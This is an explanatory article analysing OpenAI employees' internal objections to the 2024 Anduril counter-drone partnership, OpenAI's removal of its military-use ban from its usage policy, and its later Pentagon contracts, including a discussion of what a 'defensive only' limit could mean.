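# OpenAI employees' objections to the December 2024 partnership with Anduril

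## OpenAI's ban on military use, its removal, and the Anduril deal

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril Industries, an American weapons maker, announced that they would work together on AI for defending US and allied forces against drones. Some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum the same day. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report on their messages, they doubted that the company could limit the use of its technology to defence against drones. Until January 2024, OpenAI's published rules had prohibited "military and warfare" uses.

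### The companies and the technology

OpenAI started as a nonprofit that was supposed to put safeguards ahead of speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. By late 2024 it was selling large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to requests) to the public, and had begun becoming a more conventional for-profit firm.

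Anduril was founded in 2017. It builds command-and-control systems and various drones, and its customers include the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to AFP's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024). Its best-known founder is Palmer Luckey, of the virtual-reality company Oculus VR. Anduril has since become a much larger supplier. In *A turning point at the Pentagon*, Mathews (2026) treated the "mega-deal" Anduril won in March 2026 as a sign that the US Department of Defense was moving beyond small pilot projects with start-ups.

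Anduril's most relevant product here is Lattice, a software platform that combines data from many sensors into one picture for operators and connects it to defence equipment. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* reported that the Pentagon had been experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East. It also suggested a link between the OpenAI deal and Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for "edge data integration", meaning software that quickly gathers and organises large volumes of data from the battlefield and elsewhere.

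Stone and Jain, writing for Reuters, described a counter-drone system (the US military says counter-unmanned aircraft system, or CUAS) as one that detects drones and intercepts them in the air. In outline, sensors such as radars and cameras pick up an object, software and operators work out what it is and whether it is a threat, somebody decides what to do, and an interceptor or a jammer stops it. The companies saw a use for OpenAI's models in the middle of that sequence, which mostly involves making sense of a lot of data in very little time. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that the models would help turn the data into something operators and analysts could use. On that account, a language model would inform the person who decides and would not fly or fire anything itself.

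### The usage policy before and after 10 January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with its models, banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI published a rewritten policy that no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI now told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

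OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog entry for that date, at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), records only that the policies became clearer and gained more guidance for particular services. Bai (2024) catalogued the rewrite in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Bai describes a reorganisation into separate lists, with the earlier restrictions reworded under the heading "Universal". That is a fair description of most of the page, but the new version omitted the ban on military use.

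OpenAI's old policy banned both a field of activity, "military and warfare", and an act, "weapons development". The ban on the field also excluded, in practice, a kind of customer, so applying it meant finding out who was using the model and for what institution. Such a ban is easier to check than a ban on an act, but it also rules out a good deal of harmless work. A rule against an act, such as "Don't harm others", permits that work but requires OpenAI to know what eventually happens as a result of the model's output. OpenAI may not have those facts, especially when the user is an army, since the chain from output to result may be long and much of it secret. It also has to decide how remote a contribution to harm must be before it stops counting. OpenAI removed the ban on the field and kept the ban on the act, widening it slightly from developing weapons to developing or using them.

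On its natural reading, OpenAI's old policy would have barred an army supply office from using ChatGPT to draft procurement forms, because the customer is a military. A narrower reading would have allowed it, by treating "military and warfare" as only an example of physically dangerous activity, which drafting forms is not. The new policy allows it, unless any help to an organisation "whose main purpose is lethality", in The Intercept's words, counts as harm. The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform and found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork.

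The old policy was less clear about whether OpenAI could build cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA is a military customer, but the tools were meant to secure open-source software that civilian infrastructure depends on. OpenAI itself said it did not know whether the word "military" ruled out this work. The new policy allows it, provided the tools are used to repair software and not to break into it.

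The ban on military use clearly ruled out software that helps to shoot down a drone, since the customer is an armed force and the setting is combat. It is unclear whether the new rule does. A drone has no crew, so intercepting it need not hurt anyone and may save the soldiers it was heading for. Yet when OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix explained the new policy to The Intercept, he listed destroying property among the forbidden acts, and a drone is property. An interceptor that destroys it is also a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. Read literally, the rule therefore forbids such software. A reading that separates the model's role from the operator's may allow it, because the model summarises sensor data and a human uses the weapon. The wording doesn't settle how directly software may contribute to the use of a weapon, or whether "others" includes an attacker.

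So OpenAI had to decide such cases one at a time, and its current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, explicitly provides for this. The policy bans the development, procurement and use of weapons. It once again names national security as a category, now forbidding such uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. It also lets the company grant exceptions to particular partners.

### OpenAI's reasons, and three critics

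OpenAI gave two reasons for the change, a few days apart. The first was readability. Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users worldwide could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. The rewritten page also had a more permissive tone. It said people should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", within the law and without harming anyone, according to The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military*.

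Readability is a weak explanation for this particular deletion. "Military and warfare" is three words long, and The Intercept called the prohibition "plainly worded".

Felix gave a better reason in a follow-up email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. Felix wrote that some national security uses fitted OpenAI's mission, and cited the work with DARPA. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* reproduced a longer version of the statement, which added that the old policy had left it unclear whether "military" covered such beneficial work. That was a real defect, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have fixed it and left the rest of the ban in place. Deleting the phrase went far beyond what the example required, and Felix's remark that OpenAI wanted "the ability to have these discussions" reads most naturally as a wish to talk to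 military customers more widely. OpenAI was doing so by October 2024, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*. That same month, OpenAI (2024) published a general statement of its approach to national security.

The Intercept put the change to several outside experts in January. Felix was not debating them, but his emails bear on what they said.

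Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She had also worked at OpenAI as a systems safety engineer, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Khlaaf thought the new policy replaced safety with legal compliance, and pointed out that much warfare is lawful. Felix's answer was that everyone, including the military, was still forbidden to use the technology to develop or use weapons or to injure people, so legality was not the only test. He had no answer to her other worry, about reliability. Language models invent facts and reproduce biases, and Khlaaf expected military operations that relied on them to be imprecise and to kill civilians. A ban on harmful acts does not obviously cover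 such errors, because an analyst who passes on a wrong summary has not built a weapon or set out to hurt anyone.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University, could imagine OpenAI supporting "operational infrastructures" under the narrower ban on "weapons", as long as its work did not count as weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while denying any part in weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, and so did not rule out her reading. Eleven months later, OpenAI agreed to combine its models with Lattice, the sort of infrastructure she had described.

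The difficulty with Suchman's argument is that if everything in the system around a weapon counts as part of the weapon, then so do the army's radios, its maps and perhaps its payroll, and a ban on weapons again becomes a ban on military customers. Suchman might be content with that. But a company that wants to serve some military customers has to draw the line somewhere inside the system, and the January policy did not specify where.

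Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to the timing of the change, given the use of AI systems in targeting in Gaza, and to the vagueness of the new language. She asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. Felix said that the purpose of the change was clarity, but he did not mention enforcement in the parts of his emails that The Intercept quoted. Even in 2023, when the rule was still explicit, OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

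### Access through Microsoft while the ban stood

The Pentagon was reportedly experimenting with OpenAI's models in 2023, months before OpenAI removed the ban. It used them through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for the models, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* (March 2026).

The gap arose because OpenAI's usage policy governed people who used OpenAI's service, whereas Azure customers dealt with Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson said that Azure OpenAI was subject to Microsoft's terms. Microsoft was a major defence contractor and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024. Suchman and Myers West had each drawn attention to that relationship when OpenAI removed the ban.

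The evidence is decent but not conclusive. The claim about the Pentagon's experiments comes from unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 but did not say when the Pentagon got it. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The spokesperson said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025, but Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into its top-secret government cloud in May 2024. Perhaps Microsoft installed the model well before the government cleared it for live use.

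In August 2024, four months before the Anduril announcement, Microsoft and Palantir said they would offer GPT-4 and other OpenAI models to the US military and intelligence agencies, according to Fortune. Palantir is a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, and the models would be bundled with its tools, including tools for targeting.

The January deletion mattered less in one respect, because the Pentagon could apparently get access to the models with or without it. The deletion did free OpenAI to deal with the military itself, as it did in 2025 when it took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The November 2026 policy addresses the gap by requiring OpenAI's approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. Whether that constrains Microsoft presumably depends on its contract with OpenAI.

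### What OpenAI and Anduril announced

With Anduril there was no intermediary. OpenAI put its own name to the partnership, so its own rules applied directly.

The joint announcement, which ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* carries in full, describes a "strategic partnership" to improve counter-drone systems and their ability to "detect, assess and respond to" airborne threats in real time. The companies would "explore" how AI models could quickly combine urgent data, reduce the load on human operators, and improve the operators' awareness of their surroundings. All three tasks involve detecting and assessing threats, and the companies did not explain what part, if any, a model would play in responding to them. The threats they described included crewed aircraft as well as drones.

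The models would train on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations, so the deal was more than a sale of existing software. A general-purpose language model's training data is mostly books, articles and web pages, and presumably includes few records of real drone attacks. Anduril had such records, and OpenAI's staff knew how to train its models on them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help ensure that the company's technology "protects U.S. military personnel". Brian Schimpf, who runs Anduril, spoke of "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". The companies also described the project as part of a race with China for leadership in AI, and said they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to have the most advanced and safest systems available. Axios noted that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had joined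 with Palantir a month earlier to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies.

The companies disclosed no financial terms, as Defense One observed, and gave no timetable. They did not specify which models they would use, who would operate them, or whether OpenAI would be able to see what happened to its technology once the military had it. They offered "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability", but did not name an overseer or describe a protocol. *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz* (Somerville and Seetharaman, 2024) reported the only definite restriction, which was that under the agreement OpenAI's technology would not go into Anduril's other weapons systems. That limit is meaningful if it is in the contract, but the announcement does not include it or any way to check it.

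An OpenAI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the partnership was consistent with the company's policies and did not involve using its technology to develop "systems designed to harm others". Al-Sibai quoted the statement in *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones* and called the deal a "glaring loophole" in the rule against harm. Her headline overstates the deal, because the announcement concerns defence against drones and includes nothing about improving attack drones.

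The January policy forbade harming others, while the spokesperson denied helping to build systems *designed* to harm others. That wording judges a system by its purpose rather than its effects, and a counter-drone system passes fairly easily because its purpose is to stop machines. But the policy also gave developing or using weapons as an example of forbidden harm, which the quoted statement omits. To satisfy that part of the rule, OpenAI would have to hold either that an interceptor is not a weapon or that software informing the interceptor's operator plays no part in its use. The second position is more plausible, but Suchman had called it disingenuous in January.

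## What the employees objected to and how the leadership answered

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024), published at 11 a.m. San Francisco time on Wednesday 4 December, called the deal OpenAI's "most significant push yet into the defense sector". Employees discussed the deal on the company's internal forums the same day. Executives replied quickly, and some employees answered them. The Washington Post reviewed the messages and reported the exchange that week.

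The Decoder's second-hand account quotes none of the employees directly, which means that their exact words, and often their exact point, are lost.

In January, after OpenAI removed its ban on military use and announced cybersecurity work for the Pentagon, some employees were put off but never openly protested, according to Al-Sibai's summary of Wired's reporting. The December objections concerned a named partner and a specific product.

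### The complaints

Employees called for more transparency, but The Decoder does not specify whether they wanted OpenAI to tell its staff more about the decision or to tell the public more about the terms. They had grounds for both. In October OpenAI had written that it wanted to help set norms for national security work "with transparency and care", yet the announcement left out most of the terms, and the company did not immediately respond when Defense One asked for comment. Lazzaro had also pointed out in October that OpenAI's government work could be hard to trace, because official records may list only the partner firm as the primary contractor. If the Pentagon bought a counter-drone system from Anduril, those records might not show OpenAI's part in it.

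Employees also doubted that OpenAI could confine its technology to defence against drone attacks, and asked how the company would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. They had reason to ask, since the announcement listed crewed aircraft among the threats and described a partnership for "national security missions" in general. Axios called anti-drone systems the "initial focus", which is fair because the announcement set no outer limit on the partnership.

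One employee criticised OpenAI for playing down what it means to work with a weapons maker. The announcement, which ASDNews reproduced, supports this criticism. It introduces Anduril as "a defense technology company", never uses the word "weapon", and uses "lethal" only once, to describe the threats. Outside reporters were blunter. CTech's *AI drives defense innovation with OpenAI and Anduril leading the way* noted that this was OpenAI's first collaboration with a commercial weapons manufacturer, and the first time its technology would contribute directly to weapons systems. The Decoder observed that Anduril was developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

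OpenAI put its name to the release, although Anduril issued it and arms companies commonly describe themselves this way. Someone could also share the employee's complaint and still support the deal. They could think it right to help Anduril shoot down drones but want OpenAI to say plainly that it was now in that business.

Another employee worried about OpenAI's reputation, a concern someone could have without finding the partnership morally wrong. The Decoder doesn't report whose opinion of OpenAI the employee had in mind, and customers, recruits and Pentagon officials would react to the deal differently. Later events give the worry some support. When OpenAI signed a much larger agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, critics urged ChatGPT users to switch to Anthropic's Claude, which overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO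 Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). This is only weak evidence about the Anduril deal, because by 2026 Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and users had an obvious alternative.

Some employees spoke up in favour of the partnership. The Decoder does not give their reasons, so they may have accepted the executives' arguments or had their own.

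### The argument for supplying democracies

Executives stressed that the work with Anduril concerned only defensive systems. They also argued that it was crucial to provide advanced technology to democratically elected governments because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless.

OpenAI had already published the fullest version of the second reply on 24 October 2024, the day the White House released a national security memorandum on AI. According to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*, the memorandum was the first of its kind and encouraged government agencies to use AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries. OpenAI argued that AI can strengthen or undermine democratic values, so democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development". It said countries that share those values should also learn how AI, with proper safeguards, can "help protect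 people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict".

OpenAI did not claim in October that authoritarian states would build military AI anyway. The executives added that on the forum. The joint announcement with Anduril supplied a further step, warning that the United States could be "outpaced by adversaries" who would use AI to threaten other countries. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

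1. Authoritarian states will develop and use military AI whatever OpenAI does.
2. Democracies are less safe if their military AI is worse than that of their opponents.
3. So OpenAI should supply elected governments.

The first premise is hard to dispute as it stands, because one American company's refusal to work with the Pentagon would not end anyone else's weapons programme. But it assumes that the rivals' effort is fixed, and their pace may depend partly on what they see the United States doing.

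The second premise is plausible for drone defence, since an army that recognises an incoming drone too late loses soldiers. But it only supports using AI that is reliable, so Heidy Khlaaf's worry about unreliable models applies here too. Even an advanced model would leave the defence weaker than it was without one if it misread a radar track. Training on Anduril's data was presumably meant to reduce that risk.

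Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on further assumptions, including that OpenAI's participation makes a real difference. By December 2024 Microsoft, Palantir and Anthropic were already offering leading models to US defence agencies, so the Pentagon would have had such models without OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that drone defence needed OpenAI's own staff, or that the Pentagon benefits from having several suppliers. Another version of the argument is about who the other supplier would be. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that some OpenAI employees favoured making its technology available to the military to avoid giving an advantage to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That may be a good reason to sell, but it has little to do with authoritarian states.

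The other assumption is that technology supplied to an elected government stays with democracies. Some employees countered that the United States also provides weapons to authoritarian allies.

That is an accurate description of American arms policy, so supplying the United States is not the same as supplying only democracies. The US government can pass equipment on to unelected governments, and OpenAI could end up strengthening the kind of state that its executives had cited as the danger. The executives' argument does not rule this out.

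This answer is not an objection to either of the numbered premises, or to the simpler case for the deal, which is that American soldiers face drone attacks and OpenAI can help protect them. It is also compatible with a weaker conclusion, that OpenAI should supply elected governments on condition that they do not transfer the technology to authoritarian ones. And a defender of American policy could say that arming an undemocratic ally sometimes makes democracies safer, for instance because the ally hosts their troops. That reply would support the argument on security grounds, but it would be harder to reconcile with OpenAI's language about freedom and human rights.

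The answer's relevance to this deal depends on the word "allied". If the companies had promised to protect only American personnel, the employees would have been making a point about US foreign policy in general. But the announcement pairs "US" with "allied" five times, counting its headline and a quotation from Schimpf, who also spoke of filling gaps in air defence "across the world". It doesn't name the allies or require them to be democracies. OpenAI's October statement referred to countries that share its values, but the December text doesn't include that qualification. Altman mentioned only US military personnel.

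The announcement's wording about protecting allied forces covers both American crews defending those forces and sales of the system to them. Defense One illustrated its story with a 2020 photograph from a US counter-drone office at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, a hereditary monarchy. An American crew using Lattice to defend such a base would protect any Qatari personnel there without giving Qatar the system. Selling the system to Qatar's armed forces would give the technology to an unelected government. The Decoder does not report that any employee named a country or claimed that Anduril planned such a sale, so the objection was to a possibility the companies had left open.

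### Which complaints the replies met

An employee could have accepted the leadership's whole argument and still objected to how OpenAI decided on the deal and presented it. Public discussion tends to conflate such objections with objections to military work itself. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that people rarely distinguish clearly between "ethical concerns" about military AI and wider debates. During the dispute over the 2026 Pentagon contract, an OpenAI employee cited by KVIA did distinguish the work from how the company handled it, saying that many colleagues recognised the need to support the government but thought the company had rushed, and that the trouble was "partly how it was perceived, how it was communicated".

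The doubt about scope and the point about authoritarian allies are objections to the deal itself. The worry about reputation is partly an objection to the deal too, since some people would think less of OpenAI for working with Anduril however well it explained the decision. The calls for transparency and the complaint about playing things down are mostly about how OpenAI handled the deal.

The leadership's replies dealt almost entirely with the deal itself and only partly answered the objections to it. The argument about democracies is a serious answer to the view that OpenAI should do no military work at all, but The Decoder does not report anyone on the forum putting their objection quite that way. Employees had asked what would stop the technology from being used for other purposes, and the assurance that the project was purely defensive covered only its intended use. The restriction on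 Anduril's other weapons systems that Somerville and Seetharaman reported partly answers that question, but it would not prevent the military from using the counter-drone system itself against a piloted aircraft.

OpenAI had a fuller reply available. According to its October statement, its Product Policy and National Security teams formally review every potential national security use against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Executives may have cited this process on the forum, but The Decoder does not mention it. Such a review would show that someone had considered whether to accept the deal. It would be less help with the employees' question, because OpenAI cannot learn from the review alone what the Pentagon does with a system afterwards.

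The October statement may have made the complaints about conduct worse. The new work it proposed was scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying and reducing civilian harm, and it repeated the ban on destroying property and developing weapons. An employee who read it carefully would have had little reason to expect a partnership with a weapons maker six weeks later.

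The executives deserve some credit for transparency because they answered quickly and on the forum. But The Decoder does not report any new disclosure from them about the terms, or any reply to the employee who thought OpenAI was playing down its choice of partner. It quotes Altman as "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country, but does not make clear whether he said this on the forum or elsewhere. In the reported complaints, no employee disputed that soldiers deserve protection. His remark is a decent public defence of the deal, and perhaps of OpenAI's reputation, but it again describes the people who would benefit and leaves out the company that makes the weapons.

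### How far the messages show what staff thought

The evidence is too thin to call the episode a staff revolt. Somebody leaked the messages, the Post chose which to report, and The Decoder chose from those. The employees are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they were researchers who would work on the Anduril project or people in unrelated jobs. The Decoder writes of "some" employees and gives no number. It attributes the complaint about downplaying to one person and the worry about reputation to another.

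Retelling can also introduce mistakes. According to Defense One, an Anduril spokesperson said OpenAI's models would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". Al-Sibai, citing Wired, attributed the same words to an anonymous former OpenAI employee. The former employee may have been repeating the company's line, but more likely somebody mixed up the speakers. A reader who saw only Al-Sibai's version would mistake a company's promotional claim for an insider's assessment.

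Even a complete copy of the forum would not show what OpenAI employees overall thought. People who post about a controversy usually feel strongly about it. Some who object may stay silent where their managers can read their posts, and supporters may see no need to post once the company has done what they wanted. The forum could therefore understate or overstate the opposition, and outsiders can't tell which.

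A survey is better evidence on this, because researchers select the respondents and ask them the same questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers about military work, giving each respondent two applications drawn at random from three: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and military logistics. Respondents were most opposed to working on the weapons and least opposed to working on logistics. Software that helps an operator stop a drone fits none of these categories well. It is closer to combat than logistics is, but it leaves a human in charge and targets a machine. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect that OpenAI's staff were divided, but it does not show how many were on each side.

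The leadership apparently did not consider the matter settled. People briefed on the discussions told Albergotti that OpenAI spent months deliberating over whether its employees would accept giving the US military access to ChatGPT before it did so in February 2026.

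## Whether a limit to defensive use can hold

OpenAI's executives told staff that the work with Anduril concerned only defensive systems. The Decoder wrote that the line between offence and defence is blurry. It is blurry partly because people use the word "defensive" for at least four different limits.

### Four meanings of "defensive"

A limit by target confines the technology to stopping drones. Employees seem to have had this limit in mind when they asked about crewed aircraft. A limit by purpose permits whatever protects one's own forces from attack, and Altman's remark about protecting US military personnel fits this limit best. A limit by equipment permits the technology in sensors, jammers and interceptors but keeps it out of weapons built for attack. The restriction on Anduril's other weapons systems that Somerville and Seetharaman reported is roughly of this kind. A limit by contract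 permits whatever the agreement permits. Outsiders cannot tell how strict it is because the companies have not published the agreement.

Some of these limits are much easier to check than others. Anduril can find out which of its products contain an OpenAI model. Someone with access to the military's records could find out what a system fired at. A limit on purpose is harder to check, because purpose depends on intentions and armed forces describe many operations as protective.

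The announcement in ASDNews does not make clear whether the companies meant to limit the work to drones. The crewed aircraft they listed were "legacy manned platforms", meaning older models, and they wanted counter-drone systems to respond better to "potentially lethal aerial threats", which could include bombers as well as quadcopters. On a charitable reading, the companies mentioned crewed aircraft only as background about what soldiers face, and the project itself concerned drones. The limit the executives promised may not have been the one the employees were asking about.

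### A counter-drone system, step by step

A counter-drone system works in five steps: detect, track, identify, decide and intercept. Whether the target is a drone matters much more at some steps than at others.

The system detects objects with radars, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. Small drones fly low and reflect little of a radar's signal, so engineers tune the equipment to distinguish them from birds and clutter. A receiver that picks up the radio link between a drone and its pilot is useful only against drones, but a radar that can find a quadcopter will usually find an aeroplane too.

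Tracking software then joins successive readings into a path and merges reports from several sensors, so that one object does not show up as three. This works the same way for anything that moves. The software can extend the path forwards to estimate where the object is going, or backwards to estimate where it took off.

Identification is the part of the task most specific to drones. The software compares an object's size, speed, movement and radio signals with known examples, and Anduril's library of drone data would be most useful for this comparison. The software also has to distinguish drones from birds, airliners and friendly helicopters. Even the strictest limit on targets therefore depends on correct identification. If the system mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, people may die even though everyone involved meant to obey the limit.

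An operator then decides what to do, or applies a rule that a commander set in advance. The operator needs much the same information about any aircraft: what it is, where it is heading and how long there is to act. But the rules for opening fire should be very different when an aircraft has people aboard.

Some of the weapons used in the last step depend on the target being a drone. Jamming a control link does little to an aircraft with a pilot on board, and a small interceptor may be too slow to catch a jet. Guns and many missiles work against both drones and piloted aircraft.

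The companies meant to use OpenAI's models mostly for the middle three steps, and most of that work, apart from identification, also applies to other aircraft.

### Three test cases

The four limits give different answers once the target is something other than a drone in flight.

| Case | By target | By purpose | By equipment | By contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crewed aircraft approaches a base | Forbidden | Allowed if it is attacking | Allowed if the counter-drone system's own interceptor stops it | Unknown, but the announcement lists such aircraft as threats |
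| A strike on the drone's launch site | Forbidden | Arguably allowed | No OpenAI model in the strike weapon; sharing the location is unclear | Unknown |
| The same model in an attack drone | Forbidden, unless it hunts drones | Depends on the mission | Forbidden | Forbidden in Anduril's drones, if the reported restriction is in the contract |

If a helicopter flies towards a base and does not answer its radio, the sensors will pick it up whatever OpenAI and Anduril agreed. The operators need to know about it, if only to avoid shooting it down by accident, so a limit on which targets the system can be used against cannot sensibly require the system to ignore the helicopter. The limit has to apply after detection, letting the model report a crewed aircraft but not help anyone engage it. But a report that an unknown helicopter is two minutes away and closing gives a soldier with a missile launcher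 most of what they need to shoot it down. OpenAI could have the model label the object "not a drone" and offer nothing further, which would be a workable rule, but neither company announced one.

Insisting on the rule would also be odd if the helicopter were about to attack, since the soldiers on the base would deserve protection from it as much as from a drone. An employee could accept that and still object, because building software that helps to kill a pilot is more serious than building software that helps to stop a machine, and the executives' assurance left unclear which of the two staff were building.

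A limit based on purpose is harder to apply to the launch site. Destroying it may be the best way to stop the next drone, but the same reasoning extends to the workshop that assembles the drones and the headquarters that orders the attacks. There are probably people at all three. A limit based on equipment does not help much either, because the missile that hits the launch site may contain no OpenAI software and still fly to coordinates that an OpenAI model helped to work out.

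A limit by equipment works best for the attack drone, because the model is either on board or it isn't. The case is realistic for Anduril, which the Air Force contracted to build some of its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters (Novelly, 2026: *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Six other companies are competing to write the autonomy software for the programme. If one of them used an OpenAI model, an agreement between OpenAI and Anduril might not cover it.

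### The employees' objection as an argument

The Decoder relays doubts and questions from the employees, not a worked-out argument. Their worry fits three premises:

1. A model that helps to stop drones can help with other military tasks.
2. The supplier cannot see or control what the customer later does with it.
3. The customer has reasons to extend its use.

If all three are true, a limit to defence against drones will probably not last.

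The first premise is mostly right. The best objection to it is that the training data was narrow. Training on records of drone attacks should make a model better at handling drone attacks, but not necessarily at planning air strikes. This objection would be strong if the companies were training a small program from scratch on drone signatures. But they planned to start from OpenAI's most advanced models, as Axios reported, and those already had general abilities that extra training would not normally remove. Lattice is general-purpose too. Munoz's *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme* includes a screenshot of the platform controlling several uncrewed systems at once in a US Navy exercise.

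OpenAI can respond to the second premise that if a model runs in the cloud, on servers OpenAI controls, the company can filter requests, refuse some of them, update the model or cut off access. This is a much better safeguard than a published policy, but it may not suit drone defence. A crew under attack has seconds to act, and the enemy may be jamming its link to a distant data centre, so there is a good reason to run the software on computers at the site ("edge" devices). The companies did not say where the models would run.

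Even if its models ran in the cloud, OpenAI would see a request to summarise radar tracks but might not learn whether the summary went to the crew of a jammer or a missile battery. Suppliers do not always know how their tools are used. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

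Contract terms are the natural reply to the third premise. A customer that wants to extend a system's use may still keep its word, and OpenAI could end the agreement if the customer broke it. OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach, so this reply partly depends on the previous one. The customer could also ask for wider terms later, and the two sides could agree to remove the limit without anyone breaking it.

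### OpenAI's Pentagon work from 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. The examples given were mild, including health care for service members, purchasing and cyber defence, and OpenAI said all uses had to comply with its usage policy. But "warfighting" covers attack as well as defence. The procurement record, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, lists a potential value of just under $2 million and shows that the Pentagon extended the possible end date by a year, to June 2027. The $200 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how much work OpenAI has done.

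According to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage", among other aims. The Pentagon hoped to refine their models for uses including intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

The next step brought OpenAI's technology close to drones that might attack. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two defence companies picked by the Pentagon to compete for a $100 million prize by developing voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to its weapons or have authority over targets. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*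 (2026) says its reporters later reviewed a document that also described the translation role. OpenAI said the work complied with its policy.

This limits the model's function fairly precisely, but it doesn't limit its use to defence, since a commander can speak an order to attack as easily as an order to protect a convoy. Even if the model has no authority over targets, an error in translating a spoken place name could send the swarm to the wrong village.

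Also in February 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service that gives staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the model. Albergotti reported that OpenAI agreed but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, so the model could still refuse some requests.

### The agreement for classified networks

On 27 February OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published its reasons and some of the contract's wording the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI set three "red lines" that barred using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve security-cleared staff in the work.

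None of OpenAI's red lines limits the system to defensive use. The contract lets the Pentagon use it "for all lawful purposes", and many lawful military operations are attacks. OpenAI argued that running the system in the cloud would let it check for itself that nobody crossed the red lines, partly by using classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. That may be true, but a classifier can only enforce the rules it is given, and OpenAI published no rule against offensive use.

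OpenAI's summary of its red line on weapons is also stricter than the contract clause it describes. The summary rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, while the clause rules out only *independently* directing them, and only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says that later changes to the relevant laws and policies would not loosen the contract, because it refers to them as they stand today. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, disagreed, saying that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. The published wording gives a little support to each side, because it includes a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but no date in the clause on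 human control.

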